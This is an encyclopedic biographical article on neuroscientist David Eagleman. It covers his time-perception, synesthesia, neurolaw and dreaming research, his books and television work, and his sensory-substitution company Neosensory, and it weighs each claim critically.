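# David Eagleman: neuroscientist, author, founder of Neosensory and host of Inner Cosmos

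## From literature at Rice to a laboratory at Baylor

David Eagleman (born April 25, 1971) is an American neuroscientist and writer. He ran a research laboratory at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston for about ten years and now teaches at Stanford University as an adjunct professor. The public mostly knows him for his other work, which includes a book of short stories about the afterlife, a bestseller on the unconscious brain, a PBS television series, a company that turned sound into vibration on the skin, and a weekly podcast. His research has four main subjects: time perception (how the brain judges the order, timing and duration of events); synesthesia (a condition in which one kind of stimulus, such as a letter, regularly triggers a second sensation, such as a colour); brain plasticity (the brain's capacity to rewire itself in response to experience, injury or new input); and neurolaw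 (the study of how findings about the brain should bear on criminal law, sentencing and rehabilitation).

### Rice, Oxford and Baylor

Eagleman came to neuroscience by way of literature. Dawson (2015), in *The Brain Man of Baylor*, reports that by tenth grade he had written biology off as "gross" and "boring". At Rice University in Houston he began with a double major in space physics and literature, left after his second year to try screenwriting in Los Angeles, then came back and dropped science altogether. He spent his junior year at Oxford and graduated in 1993 with a degree in British and American literature, according to Closer To Truth's *David Eagleman*. (In a question-and-answer page from Lafayette College, the screenwriting comes after the degree. Dawson's order fits the dates better, since he started his doctorate in the year he graduated.)

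During his last semester, a magazine article about the brain led Eagleman to read everything he could find on the subject. He applied to Baylor's doctoral programme months after the deadline and was admitted, although he had no biology on his transcript. He had told the admissions panel that this would probably count against him, but that he had read many books about the brain and they should ask him what he knew.

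Read Montague was his adviser from 1993 to 1998, according to *David Eagleman* on Neurotree, an academic family tree. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. David M. Eagleman* gives his thesis title as "Computational properties of extracellular calcium dynamics", a subject very different from the work that made him known. Neurons need calcium to signal to each other. When an electrical pulse reaches the end of the sending cell, calcium flows in from the fluid outside and triggers the release of a chemical message. Most research had followed the calcium once it was inside. In *Computational Properties of Peri-Dendritic Calcium Fluctuations* (1998), Egelman (as Eagleman then spelled his name) and Montague asked what happens to the calcium left outside.

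A pulse also travels backwards into the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input. Channels open there, calcium rushes in, and the fluid just outside loses the same amount. The gap between neighbouring cells is only about 20 nanometres wide and holds little calcium, so the two men reasoned that the level would drop sharply, leaving a terminal across the gap with less calcium to draw on for its next release. They simulated a block of tissue about six micrometres on a side and tracked the calcium in each small piece of gap as it diffused, entered cells and came back out. They checked the program against a much slower one that moved individual calcium ions at random, and the results agreed to within 1 percent.

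In the simulation, dendrites that fired together made the dip deeper and longer. Egelman and Montague proposed that such dips could act as a fast signal that picks out a small volume of tissue. Their modelling showed that such a signal was physically possible, but they did not record one in a brain.

### The flash-lag illusion

After his doctorate, Eagleman took a postdoctoral fellowship with the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski at the Salk Institute in La Jolla, California. There he turned to perception, and in March 2000 the two published a study of the flash-lag illusion in *Science*. In this illusion, a flash shown exactly beside a moving object appears to lag behind it. In their version, a ring travels round a circular path on a screen and a white disc flashes in the middle of the ring, but the viewer sees the disc trailing behind. People sometimes notice the same effect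 in the blinking lights of an aeroplane at night.

One popular explanation was that the brain predicts where moving objects will be. A moving object changes position while signals travel from the eye to awareness, so the visual system might shift it forward along its path to make up for the delay. The brain can't predict a flash, so the flash isn't shifted and seems to lag behind. In the Salk Institute's press release for the study, *We Live In The Past, Salk Scientists Discover* (2000), Eagleman called this idea "intuitively very appealing" but said he had reasons to doubt it. A second explanation, the latency difference, was that the brain processes moving objects faster than flashed ones.

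To test whether the brain extrapolates from earlier motion, Eagleman and Sejnowski varied only what came after the flash. From the next video frame on, the ring kept moving, stopped or reversed, in random order. Five people judged whether the disc appeared above or below the centre of the ring. If their brains were extrapolating, they should have made the same error in all three kinds of trial, which were identical up to and including the flash.

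It did not. When the ring kept going, people saw the disc as centred only if it had appeared about 5.4 degrees ahead (degrees here measure distance round the circular path). When the ring stopped, the illusion vanished, and people placed the disc correctly to within half a degree. When the ring reversed, the error switched sides, to about 6.5 degrees the other way. The experimenters then removed the earlier motion. The ring and flash appeared together on a blank screen, and the ring began to move one frame later. The errors were essentially the same, even though there was no prior path to extrapolate from.

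The next experiment measured how long after the flash motion still affects the illusion. The ring started moving in one direction and reversed after 13 to 80 milliseconds. The illusion needed 67 to 80 milliseconds of steady movement to reach nearly its full size. A reversal after a single frame reversed the illusion's direction, and a reversal after 26 milliseconds cancelled it, which showed that motion after the first 10 or 20 milliseconds still mattered.

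A difference in latency could explain the first of these results, since a slow flash would reach awareness only after the ring had gone on, stopped or turned back. To test this, Eagleman and Sejnowski showed the flash before the ring. Ten people adjusted a briefly flashed pointer until it seemed to point at the spot where a moving ring first appeared, with the ring appearing up to 53 milliseconds after the pointer. If latency caused the error, a lead of that size should have changed it, but people set the pointer about 6 degrees too far along whatever the delay.

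The conclusion was postdiction, the idea that what we perceive at a given moment depends partly on what happens just after it. On this account, the flash resets the visual system's record of the ring's motion. The system then gathers roughly 80 milliseconds of new motion, works out a position from it, and assigns that position to the moment of the flash. Eagleman compared this to a "live" television show that airs a few seconds late so that editors can step in. Engineers similarly use later measurements to estimate an earlier one, a technique called smoothing. Vision researchers already knew of a comparable effect, colour phi, in which two dots of different colours appear one after the other and viewers see a single dot that changes colour halfway along. Viewers cannot know the second colour before the second dot appears, so their experience of the change must form afterwards.

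The experiments are strong evidence against simple extrapolation, even with so few viewers, because the error changed sign with nothing altered before the flash. Defenders of prediction can still say that the visual system projects the ring forward and then overwrites the projection when the ring stops or turns. But they would be accepting that later signals change what people see at the moment of the flash, which is most of what postdiction asserts. Postdiction is less secure as an explanation of the illusion. A year later, Krekelberg and Lappe (2001) reviewed the field and still had extrapolation, different processing delays and integration over time as candidates. The Illusions Index's *Flash-lag Illusion* also cites work on shifts of attention and describes a lack of consensus about the mechanism. The figure of 80 milliseconds is an average, and it sets only a minimum for the delay before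 awareness, so the real delay could be longer.

### The laboratory in Houston

Eagleman set up his first laboratory at the University of Texas medical school in Houston. Neurotree lists Chess Stetson, later the first author of the free-fall study, as his graduate student there from 2003 to 2006. By 2007 Eagleman was at Baylor, and a paper from that year gives both addresses. At Baylor he held joint appointments in neuroscience and psychiatry, according to the Guggenheim Foundation's *David M. Eagleman*. He was still directing Baylor's Laboratory for Perception and Action at the start of 2016, when TMC Pulse (2016), the magazine of Houston's medical district, ran a feature on his television series. He was therefore at Baylor from about 2006 or 2007 to 2016, before he moved to Stanford.

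The Eagleman Laboratory for Perception and Action described its work under four headings: time perception, synesthesia, neurolaw and sensory substitution. Sensory substitution means delivering the information of one sense through another, and this work produced a vibrating vest for deaf people that later became the basis of a company. The staff included a Harvard-trained lawyer, a chemical engineer who analysed crime records and a laboratory manager who was also a working Houston actor.

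The work on time continued from the Salk experiments. *Brain Time* (Eagleman, 2009), an essay for the website Edge, describes the underlying puzzle. The brain processes hearing, sight and touch at different speeds and through different circuits, yet a person experiences one event at one time. In 2006, Eagleman, Stetson and others had found that the brain's sense of order is adjustable. People who got used to a short delay between their own action and its result sometimes perceived the result as coming before the action once the experimenters removed the delay. The free-fall experiment tested whether perceived duration and speed of vision could also vary independently.

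### The free-fall experiment

The question went back to a fall from the roof of a half-built house when Eagleman was eight. The fall lasted less than a second, but he remembered it in great detail, as he recounted in KPBS's *Why A Brush With Death Triggers The Slow-Mo Effect* (2010). Survivors of car crashes and other accidents also told him that the world had gone into slow motion. If that were literally true, as in a film, a frightened person should take in more snapshots per second and so see things that normally blur.

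To test this, Eagleman needed to terrify people safely. He first took his students to the roller coasters at Six Flags AstroWorld in Houston, but nothing there scared them enough. He then found an amusement park in Dallas with a tower from which people drop backwards, unattached, into a net. Everyone rated the fear 10 out of 10.

*Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) describes a platform 46 metres up and a free fall of 31 metres lasting 2.49 seconds. Popular accounts disagree about the height, mostly because they mix up the two distances. The 150 feet given in *Does time really slow down when you're in fear for your life?*, on Eagleman's site, is the height of the platform, while the 100 feet in PBS's *Profile* is the distance people fell.

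The measuring device was a display worn on the forearm like a large wristwatch. It alternated between a number and its negative, in which the lit dots went dark and the dark dots lit up. Anyone can read the number when the display alternates slowly. Above a certain rate, the wearer sees only an even glow, because the visual system merges images that arrive within a short window. On the ground, the experimenters sped up the display in steps of 6 milliseconds until each volunteer failed to read it. The average threshold was 47.4 milliseconds for the 13 people tested by day and 33.4 milliseconds for the 7 tested by night. The experimenters later excluded one woman who kept her eyes shut throughout the fall.

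For the jump they set the display 6 milliseconds faster than the volunteer's own limit, so that only someone with sharper timing than usual could read it. By day that meant an average of about 41 milliseconds. Vision running 36 percent faster would have brought the threshold down to about 35, and the digits should have become legible. (The figure of 36 percent comes from the other half of the experiment.)

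Seven volunteers also estimated how long the fall lasted. After watching someone else fall, each imagined taking the drop and timed it on a stopwatch. After their own fall, they timed it again from memory. The average estimate rose 36 percent, from 2.17 seconds to 2.96. The fall actually took 2.49 seconds, so the remembered time was about a fifth too long and the imagined time was too short.

But nobody saw faster during the fall. Stetson and colleagues calculated from the ground tests that people would have identified the digits with 79 percent accuracy if their vision had sped up to match. Their actual accuracy in the air was far lower, and no better than that of a control group that stayed on the ground. The experimenters had jerked the controls' wrists to mimic the landing. Both groups beat chance, perhaps because practice had helped them or because a jolt of the wrist separates the images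 a little.

So one part of subjective time stretched while another did not, which is hard to reconcile with a single inner clock that speeds up or slows down. Eagleman attributes the stretching to memory. We ordinarily remember very little of what we sense, but he thinks that in an emergency the brain stores far more, with help from the amygdala, a structure involved in emotional memory. When the person looks back, the extra detail makes the event seem to have lasted longer.

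Stetson and colleagues presented that last step as speculation, and it should be treated that way, because they tested eyesight and did not measure how much anyone remembered or whether people with richer memories gave longer estimates. The duration result comes from only seven people and compares an imagined fall with a real one, which differ in more than fear. Because the display ran 6 milliseconds past each person's limit, the test might also have missed a small gain in speed, such as one below 15 percent in daylight.

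Other researchers have doubted the memory account for different reasons. Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, groups the possible explanations into four: the senses record more, the brain samples more of what they record, the brain processes it faster, or memory stores it more densely. He notes that Arstila and Phillips reject the memory explanation and argue for faster processing. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* (2020) adds attention as a possible cause, since a driver who sees a car coming has good reason to track its timing closely, and doing so can make an interval seem longer. The free-fall data rule out a large gain in the speed of reading a flickering display, but they don't test whether thinking gets faster. The memory account is still common, and *The mind's clock in sport* (2026) repeats it, though it gives the length of the fall as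 about two minutes.

### The synesthesia battery

Synesthesia poses a different measurement problem. Someone who says that J is dark purple may be describing a real perception, a childhood association or a whim, and researchers disagreed for a long time about whether the condition was perceptual at all. Evidence of consistency helped settle the question. *SynesthesiaColorPicker* (2026) explains that synesthetes easily choose the same colour for a letter months or years apart, which other people find nearly impossible. The drawback of checking for this consistency is having to wait between tests.

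In 2007 Eagleman and four colleagues published a free online battery that tests for synesthesia in one sitting. It presents the letters A to Z and the digits 0 to 9 three times each in random order, and the person picks a colour each time, as *Is synaesthesia a dominantly female trait?* describes. The program then measures how far apart the three choices for each character lie in red-green-blue colour space and averages the result over all the characters. Identical choices would score zero. Synesthetes score 1.0 or below and other people usually around 2.0, according to *Investigation of the relationship between neuroplasticity and grapheme-color synesthesia* (2024).

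Someone with a good memory could in principle fake a low score, so the battery has a second part. Participants see characters in colour and must quickly decide whether each colour matches their own for that character. Someone relying on a memorised list should be slower and make more mistakes.

For eight years, it was an open question whether one session could replace months of retesting. Carmichael, Down and colleagues (2015) examined it in *Validating a standardised test battery for synesthesia*, using 2,847 people recruited from the general population. Earlier users of the battery had mostly tested volunteers who already believed they had synesthesia. Eagleman was a co-author of the 2015 study, so it was not a fully independent check. Later researchers treat the battery as validated and still use it.

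The online test also reached more people than any laboratory could have tested in person. In 2011 Eagleman, Scott Novich and Sherry Cheng analysed the answers of 19,133 people who had said which of 22 kinds of synesthesia they had. The kinds fell into five clusters. Someone who sees coloured letters, for example, is likely to see coloured weekdays too, but seeing coloured letters is a much weaker predictor of seeing colours when hearing music. Other clusters covered colours triggered by sensations such as touch or pain, the placing of sequences in space, and pairings that don't involve vision. This suggests that synesthesia is a single name for several conditions with partly separate causes.

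The evidence for that is indirect. These people had referred themselves, and ticking a box for coloured music doesn't show that they would pass a test for it. Ward and Simner (2023), in *How do different types of synesthesia cluster together?*, later asked 2,925 synesthetes about 164 possible types and found a similar pattern with different boundaries. There were around seven groupings, and some common types belonged to none. Both studies found that the types cluster, but the number of clusters seems to depend a good deal on which types the questionnaire includes.

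### Neuroscience and the law

Eagleman's fourth line of work had less to do with perception. He founded an initiative at Baylor to bring neurobiologists, lawyers and policy makers together on how brain science should affect lawmaking, punishment and rehabilitation. It existed by June 2009, when the author note in *Brain Time* listed him as its director, and it soon became the Initiative on Neuroscience and Law. The list of neurolaw papers on Eagleman's site starts in 2008, with an article in *Houston Lawyer* magazine. By the autumn of 2015 the initiative had become the Center for Science and Law. According to Stanford University's *David Eagleman*, it is now an independent non-profit that he still directs. He made his case about criminal blame mainly in print for general readers, while the organisation's output is more practical.

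The largest project of the Center for Science & Law is a database of criminal records. National datasets often don't show whether two arrests involve the same person, which makes reoffending hard to study, and differences between state laws make comparison harder. Since 2012, the center has been collecting records that follow cases from arrest to outcome. It now holds tens of millions of them, spanning nearly seven decades. A grant to Eagleman at Baylor for 2014 to 2016, listed on Neurotree, helped pay for the work.

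The other main product is a risk assessment that runs on an iPad. A defendant plays short games that measure impulsivity, aggression and empathy, and a model uses the results to estimate the chance of rearrest. The center reports that the assessment predicts rearrest at least as well as those courts already use. The center's claim that leaving out race and criminal history eliminates racial bias is too strong, because errors can still fall unequally on different groups, and rearrest, the outcome the model predicts, depends partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

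## Books and a television series, 2009 to 2020

Eagleman wrote for the public throughout his years at Baylor. He told Robert Jensen, for the Texas Observer article *The Soul Seeker*, that while growing up in Albuquerque he had hoped to be the next Carl Sagan, the astronomer who presented the television series *Cosmos*. But his first widely read book was fiction.

### *Sum* and possibilianism

*Sum: Forty Tales from the Afterlives* (2009) is a collection of very short stories, each describing a different life after death. In the title story, you relive your whole life with its events grouped by kind. You sleep for thirty years at a stretch, and you go through all your pain at once, after which nothing hurts again. Eventually you start daydreaming about a life like the one you had, in which the events come mixed together in small pieces.

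In another story, people die three times: when the body stops working, when it goes into the grave, and when somebody says their name for the last time. They wait for the third death in a kind of lobby. Some are desperate to leave but can't, because strangers on Earth keep repeating their names and getting the facts wrong.

The stories contradict one another, and Eagleman didn't mean any of them as a serious proposal. According to his website, the book has appeared in 33 languages, and composers have turned it into two operas. The musician Brian Eno wrote and performed a score for a staging at the Sydney Opera House.

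While promoting *Sum* on American public radio in February 2009, Eagleman was asked whether he was an atheist or religious. He answered that he was a "possibilian", a word his friend Robbie Parrish had coined. Possibilianism, as he uses the term, rejects certainty about both religion and atheism and explores many hypotheses. He argues that we know too little about the universe to rule out every kind of god, and too much to believe any particular religion's story. He compares science to a pier that each generation extends further into the ocean but that will never cover the water.

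Eagleman distinguishes possibilianism from agnosticism, which he finds dull. He says agnostics take the traditional story they grew up with, perhaps a bearded man on a cloud, and say they don't know whether it is true. A possibilian is supposed to think up new stories, hold several in mind at once, and check them against the available evidence.

Eagleman applies the same attitude to consciousness. He told Jensen that neuroscientists could be in the same position as people who have never seen a radio and find one playing. When they pull out a wire, the voice stops, so they conclude that the parts inside produce the voice. They are right that it depends on the parts, but they don't know that radio waves exist. Eagleman wasn't claiming that any such unknown force exists. He also admitted to an intuition, for which he had no evidence, that he was something more than his body. He sounded surer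 ten years later in a Nautilus interview, *Your Brain Makes You a Different Person Every Day* (2020), where he said there was "no doubt about this idea that you are your brain."

The best-known criticism came from Sam Harris, one of the "new atheists" who attacked religion in popular books in the 2000s. In *Whither Eagleman?* (2011), he replied that there is no middle position. He wrote that he and Richard Dawkins had never claimed they could prove God doesn't exist, only that the God of Abraham has the same standing as Poseidon, and that Eagleman agreed. The new atheists weren't hostile to strange ideas either, he argued, and none of them had attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom for suggesting that the universe might be a computer simulation, because Bostrom had arguments. Harris concluded that Eagleman was simply an atheist and that possibilianism was "just a piece of performance art."

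Eagleman had agreed to a public exchange but did not answer the letter. He later wrote on his blog that its aggressive tone showed why a third voice was needed. This doesn't address the argument. If atheism means judging that the gods people worship very probably don't exist, Eagleman appears to be an atheist, and he adds advice about keeping an open mind.

The biologist Jerry Coyne also questioned the advice. In *Eagleman vs. Harris* (2011), on Why Evolution Is True, he asked why an open mind should have room for God but not for fairies or leprechauns, and why anyone would be content to hold incompatible ideas without trying to find out which was true. Scientists do consider rival hypotheses while they lack data, but Eagleman had said on the radio that he was open to ideas nobody can yet test. He gives no rule for deciding which of those ideas deserve attention.

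### *Incognito* and the argument about blame

*Incognito: The Secret Lives of the Brain* came out in May 2011 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. In it, Eagleman argues that people have no access to most of what their brains do. According to The Millions' *Mind Control* (2011), he presents this as the latest in a series of demotions for humanity: Galileo removed the Earth from the centre of the solar system, Darwin made humans one twig on the tree of life, and neuroscience has now removed the conscious self from the centre of the mind.

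Eagleman uses a demonstration to show that people can't describe a movement they make every day. He asks them to hold an imaginary steering wheel and move from the left lane to the right. Most people turn the wheel to the right and then straighten it, which would put the car on the pavement. A driver has to turn right, come back through the centre, turn just as far to the left, and then straighten up.

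In *Your Brain Knows a Lot More Than You Realize*, Eagleman (2011) illustrates the same gap in judgement with people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. Male and female chicks look almost identical, and the experts couldn't say what cue they were using. They trained apprentices by telling them whether each guess was right, and after some weeks the apprentices could do it too. British plane spotters in the Second World War, who could tell returning aircraft from German bombers, couldn't explain their method either, but they also taught it by feedback. These cases show that people can have a skill without being able to describe it. They are weaker support for the larger claim that conscious thought counts for little, since sorting chicks is very unlike deciding whether to change jobs.

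Eagleman's other main idea is that the brain works like a "team of rivals", in which different networks compete to control behavior and none of them is the real person. When someone on a diet looks at a chocolate cake, circuits that respond to immediate reward push toward eating it, while circuits in the frontal lobes that represent long-term interests push against it.

This leads to the most controversial part of the book, on crime. Eagleman also published the argument in *The Atlantic* in July 2011 as *The Brain on Trial*. It runs roughly like this:

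1. What people want and decide depends on the physical state of their brains.
2. Nobody chooses the genes and early environment that shape the brain.
3. There is therefore no meaningful way to divide a crime into the part that was the offender's biology and the part that was the offender.
4. In practice, courts excuse people whose brain problems doctors can detect. As detection improves, defendants whom courts now blame will move into the excused group, so a verdict of guilt partly reflects the technology of the day.
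5. Courts should therefore stop asking how blameworthy offenders are, and ask how likely they are to offend again and what could change that.

Eagleman uses medical cases to argue that behaviour depends on the brain. One is that of Charles Whitman, who shot dozens of people from a tower at the University of Texas in 1966. Whitman had left a note asking for an autopsy because he suspected something had changed in his brain. The examiner found a tumour the width of a nickel pressing on the amygdala, which helps regulate fear and aggression. Eagleman calls Whitman's suspicion "spot-on", but this goes beyond the evidence, since one autopsy can't show that the tumour caused the killings.

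A second case is much stronger. In 2000 a 40-year-old man whom Eagleman calls Alex developed a sudden sexual interest in children, and doctors found a massive tumour behind his forehead. The interest went away when surgeons removed the tumour, came back when it regrew, and went away again after a second operation. Similarly, some Parkinson's patients became compulsive gamblers while taking a drug that imitates dopamine, and stopped when their doctors lowered the dose. One patient lost more than $200,000 in six months.

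To show how much people are affected by genes they did not choose, Eagleman describes a set of genes that 98.1 percent of death-row inmates carry and whose carriers are eight times as likely to be arrested for murder. He then reveals that he means the Y chromosome. He also cites childhood harms such as abuse, head injury and lead poisoning.

In his alternative system, judges would base sentences on statistics. He cites research that followed about 23,000 released sex offenders for an average of five years. Psychiatrists and parole boards had predicted reoffending barely better than a coin toss, but statistical tables did far better. Earlier sexual offences were among the strongest predictors, while some intuitive signs, such as low remorse, had no predictive power.

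He also wanted offenders to practise self-control in what he called a "prefrontal workout". His colleagues Stephen LaConte and Pearl Chiu had begun putting smokers in a brain scanner and showing them pictures of cigarettes, along with a bar that rose with activity in the networks involved in craving. The smokers tried different ways of thinking until the bar went down, then repeated what worked. Eagleman hoped to offer something like this to prisoners near release, but said nobody yet knew whether it was effective.

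Eagleman argues that explaining a crime doesn't excuse it, and that courts would still keep dangerous people locked up, some of them for life. He writes "Who cares?" about whether an abusive childhood makes a serial killer less blameworthy, because the judge has to protect the public either way.

The legal scholar Stephen Morse has long made a more basic objection to arguments of this type. Every act has causes, so if having causes removed responsibility, nobody would be responsible for anything. Legal responsibility depends instead on whether defendants could understand what they were doing and respond to reasons, and most offenders could. Eagleman has to answer with the fourth step, that guilt shouldn't depend on what scanners can currently detect. But a court can often judge people's ability to reason from what they say and do, without a scanner. The shifting line is mainly a problem for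 courts that treat a brain abnormality as an excuse in itself.

Another problem with dropping blame is that blame limits punishment as well as justifying it. If only future risk mattered, a shoplifter who was sure to reoffend could serve longer than a murderer who wasn't. Eagleman replies to people who find statistical sentencing inhumane that the present system is worse, because unattractive defendants get longer sentences and prisons are full of people with mental illnesses. He would also require the state to publish its data and equations, which would help people find errors but wouldn't limit sentences. His argument for better prediction and treatment is persuasive, and a court could adopt both while still using blame to set a maximum sentence.

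### *The Brain* and the smaller books

In October 2015, PBS broadcast Eagleman's Sagan-style series, *The Brain with David Eagleman*, which he wrote and presented. Its six hour-long episodes cover how the brain constructs reality, how it makes a person who they are, who or what is in control, how people decide, why they need one another, and what technology might turn them into. The third episode returns to the theme of *Incognito*. In it, Eagleman races a ten-year-old champion at stacking cups while both wear caps that record electrical activity in the brain. The boy wins easily, and his brain is much less active than Eagleman's because long practice has made the movements automatic.

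A companion book, *The Brain: The Story of You*, covers the same six questions. Books from Scotland, a bookselling site, calls the series Emmy-nominated in an author note but doesn't name a category, and Eagleman doesn't mention a nomination in the biography on his website.

His other books are mostly collaborations. He wrote *Wednesday Is Indigo Blue* (2009), about synesthesia, with the neurologist Richard Cytowic, and the university textbook *Brain and Behavior* (2016) with the psychiatrist Jonathan Downar. He wrote *Why the Net Matters* (2010) alone and later reissued it as *The Safety Net*. It is about how the internet could protect civilisation from the kinds of disaster that destroyed earlier civilisations, such as epidemics and the loss of knowledge. In *The Runaway Species* (2017), he and the composer Anthony Brandt argue that people create by bending, breaking or blending what already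 exists. Eagleman also made a Netflix documentary on creativity, *The Creative Brain* (2019), in which he interviews artists, inventors and others about how they work.

### *Livewired*

*Livewired: The Inside Story of the Ever-Changing Brain* (August 2020) is about brain plasticity, a term Eagleman uses reluctantly. He told Nautilus that plastic keeps the shape it is given, whereas the brain never stops changing. The word "livewired" is also meant to discourage comparisons with computers, since a brain's hardware and software are practically the same thing.

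Eagleman argues that humans are born unusually unfinished. In Stanford's *Can you rethink how you think?*, he explains that a zebra can walk within hours of birth, while a human baby has to absorb language, movement and culture from its surroundings. The benefit is flexibility, and one of his examples is Matthew, a boy who had half his brain surgically removed and grew up so well that people who meet him don't realize it.

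Eagleman attributes this flexibility to competition, comparing neurons fighting for territory to plants in a forest fighting for light. When an area of the brain stops receiving input, neighbouring areas take it over. In people born blind, the visual cortex, at the back of the head, responds to touch and sound. The change can begin quickly. In one experiment, sighted volunteers who wore blindfolds for five days while learning Braille became better at telling the characters apart than volunteers who had the same training without blindfolds. The blindfolded volunteers' visual cortex had started to respond to touch, and when the experimenters disrupted it with magnetic pulses, the advantage disappeared. In another experiment, touch-related activity appeared in the visual cortex after only 40 to 60 minutes of blindfolding.

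Many neuroscientists have described such findings in terms of takeover, but Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that takeover doesn't happen. They accept that brains adapt and that blind people's visual areas become more responsive to other senses. But they think this comes from strengthening connections that were there all along, and that no area acquires a new kind of job. In sighted people, too, some higher visual areas respond to touch and sound. One region that handles the sight of body parts also responds when blind people recognise hands by touch, so its job stays the same and only the source of information differs. Makin and Krakauer also point to children born with dense cataracts. After surgery, some of them as old as 12, they could make out some things immediately and even fell for visual illusions, which is surprising if other senses had spent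 years occupying the visual cortex. (Some of these children may have had a little sight before the surgery.)

Part of this is compatible with *Livewired*, because Eagleman himself has suggested that the fast changes under a blindfold come from unmasking existing connections. But it weakens the book's picture of brain regions taking over unused neighbouring areas, and it also matters for the book's most original idea.

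### The defensive activation theory

Eagleman proposed that dreams exist to protect the visual cortex. If unused brain areas lose territory to the other senses within an hour, the visual cortex is at risk every night, because a sleeping animal can still hear, smell and feel but can't see. For nearly all of evolutionary history, nights were dark for about twelve hours. He set out the theory in *Livewired* and then in a paper with Don Vaughn, a neuroscientist who had met him while in high school and later worked in his Houston laboratory.

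The mechanism concerns REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements in which most vivid dreaming occurs. About every 90 minutes, a group of cells in the brainstem paralyses the main muscles and sends bursts of activity through a relay station to the visual cortex. The sleeper experiences these bursts as sights. Eagleman and Vaughn (2021), in *The Defensive Activation Theory*, suggest that the bursts keep the visual cortex active enough to resist takeover by other senses. They also suggest that visual connections weaken during sleep until they cross a threshold, which triggers the next burst.

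The theory predicts that animals with more plastic brains need more REM sleep. Nobody has measured plasticity in the visual cortex of most primates, so Eagleman and Vaughn used the pace of development as a stand-in, assuming that slower-growing species have more plastic brains. They collected the ages at weaning and adolescence for 25 primate species, and the age at first moving about independently for 18 of them. They then compared these ages with the share of sleep spent in REM. Humans, the slowest to mature, had the highest share at 21 percent. The grey mouse lemur, which reaches adolescence in two months, had 7 percent.

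All three correlations were statistically significant but modest. The age at independent movement accounted for 32 percent of the variation in REM sleep, adolescence for 22 percent and weaning for 17 percent. A model combining them explained 29 percent after adjusting for the number of measures. There are exceptions: Bornean orangutans wean their young at about four and a half years and pigtail macaques at under one, yet both spend 12 percent of their sleep in REM.

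Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. Some researchers think REM sleep helps with learning, and they would also expect more of it in animals that have more to learn. The regressions also treat each species as independent evidence, although Eagleman and Vaughn found that both REM sleep and slow development increase with closeness to humans. Related species inherit many traits together, so 25 species provide fewer than 25 independent data points.

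Their second piece of evidence was that REM sleep and plasticity both decline with age. REM takes up about half of a newborn's sleep and much less of an adult's. Knopper and Hansen (2023), in *Locus coeruleus and the defensive activation theory of rapid eye movement sleep*, checked this against newer evidence and found a weaker match. In an analysis of 4,171 people, REM's share of sleep stayed at around 20 to 22 percent from the twenties to about age 80. Other research suggested that the adult visual cortex stays more plastic than scientists used to think. If both hold steady in adulthood, that doesn't refute the theory, as Knopper and Hansen point out, but it removes the parallel adult decline as evidence for it.

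Elephants seem to contradict the theory, since they get a few minutes of REM sleep at most. Eagleman and Vaughn reply that elephants sleep only about two hours a night and see well in the dark, so their visual cortex is rarely idle. They predict that elephants get more REM sleep on moonless nights, when they see poorly. But they say that finding no difference would only mean that REM sleep doesn't respond to nightly conditions, so the test could more easily support the theory than weaken it.

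The theory mainly lacks evidence that a night without visual activity does any harm. In *A New Theory of Dreaming*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2020) raised this objection to an early version of the paper, noting that rapid changes do occur but nobody had shown that they were strong enough to damage vision. The blindfold research gives some reason to doubt that they are, because the volunteers' visual areas stopped responding to touch and sound within a day of the blindfold coming off. If Makin and Krakauer are right that such changes only strengthen existing connections, there may be little for dreams to protect against.

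Eagleman and Vaughn point out that some antidepressants suppress REM sleep and also cause blurred vision, though doctors usually attribute the blurring to dry eyes. When *Nautilus* asked whether we might lose the ability to see if we didn't dream, Eagleman said "Exactly", a far stronger claim than the data support.

Neuroskeptic proposed testing the theory directly by scanning volunteers before and after 24 hours, blindfolding some and disrupting REM sleep in some. If the theory is right, the visual cortex should respond most to touch and sound in blindfolded people who lose REM sleep. Eagleman and Vaughn suggested similar experiments. *The Sentinel Sleep Theory* (Spinassi, 2026) lists the theory among the explanations of REM sleep that have failed to win general acceptance, then proposes that REM sleep keeps a vulnerable sleeper closer to alertness.

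## Neosensory, from vest to wristband to closure

*Livewired* also sets out the idea behind Eagleman's company, that the brain will learn to use almost any signal that carries useful information, whichever sense delivers it. Paul Bach-y-Rita had tried this decades earlier with blind volunteers. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (Eagleman and Perrotta, 2023) describes how they sat in a converted dental chair while a grid of 400 Teflon tips pressed a camera's picture into their backs, and learned to recognise simple objects. Eagleman wanted to do something similar for deaf people by turning sound into touch.

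The Neosensory page on Eagleman's website dates the project to 2013. He and Scott Novich, a doctoral student who had worked with him on synesthesia, set out to build a vest called the Versatile Extra-Sensory Transducer, or VEST. Rice undergraduates worked on it under Novich's supervision, according to The Daily Orange's *Rice University students create sensory substitution device to allow deaf people*. Eagleman presented the vest in a TED talk in March 2015. The same year, with support from the investment firm True Ventures, the project left his laboratory and became an independent company, with Eagleman as chief executive.

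### From sound to vibration

The vest and the later wristband imitate the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies and sends the result to the brain. A microphone picks up sound, and a small processor splits it into frequency bands and measures how loud each one is. Each band has its own place on the skin, and the motor there vibrates harder when the band is louder. A barking dog and a running tap therefore produce different patterns.

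The wearer then has to learn what the patterns mean. Eagleman and Perrotta report that on the first day people can at least tell that there is a noise. They soon start to distinguish common sounds, such as a doorbell or someone calling their name, and after a few days they stop noticing the vibrations themselves. After six months, one man said that he no longer felt a buzz and then interpreted it. Instead, he told them, "I perceive the sound in my head." Eagleman and Perrotta add that nobody can verify such a report.

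A brain-imaging study found that a similar device on the wrist activated brain areas for both hearing and touch. Eagleman would expect this result, but so would Makin and Krakauer, because existing connections between these areas could produce it.

### How much the skin can carry

The cochlea conveys sound far better than the skin does. Matching it would take several thousand motors, more than would fit on a person, so any practical device has to compress the sound and discard most of the detail.

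Novich and Eagleman published measurements of some of the skin's limits in 2015. They put vibrating motors on people's lower backs and asked them to identify patterns. People did worst when the patterns differed only in which motors were vibrating. Patterns that also changed over time, such as a sweep from one motor to the next, conveyed the most information. Varying the intensity also worked much better than varying location alone.

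A second experiment helped explain this. Two patterns had to be at least 6 centimetres apart for people to distinguish them more than 80 percent of the time, but the motors in the first experiment were only 2.5 centimetres apart. A sweep partly gets around the problem, because people can feel the movement even when they can't pick out each motor.

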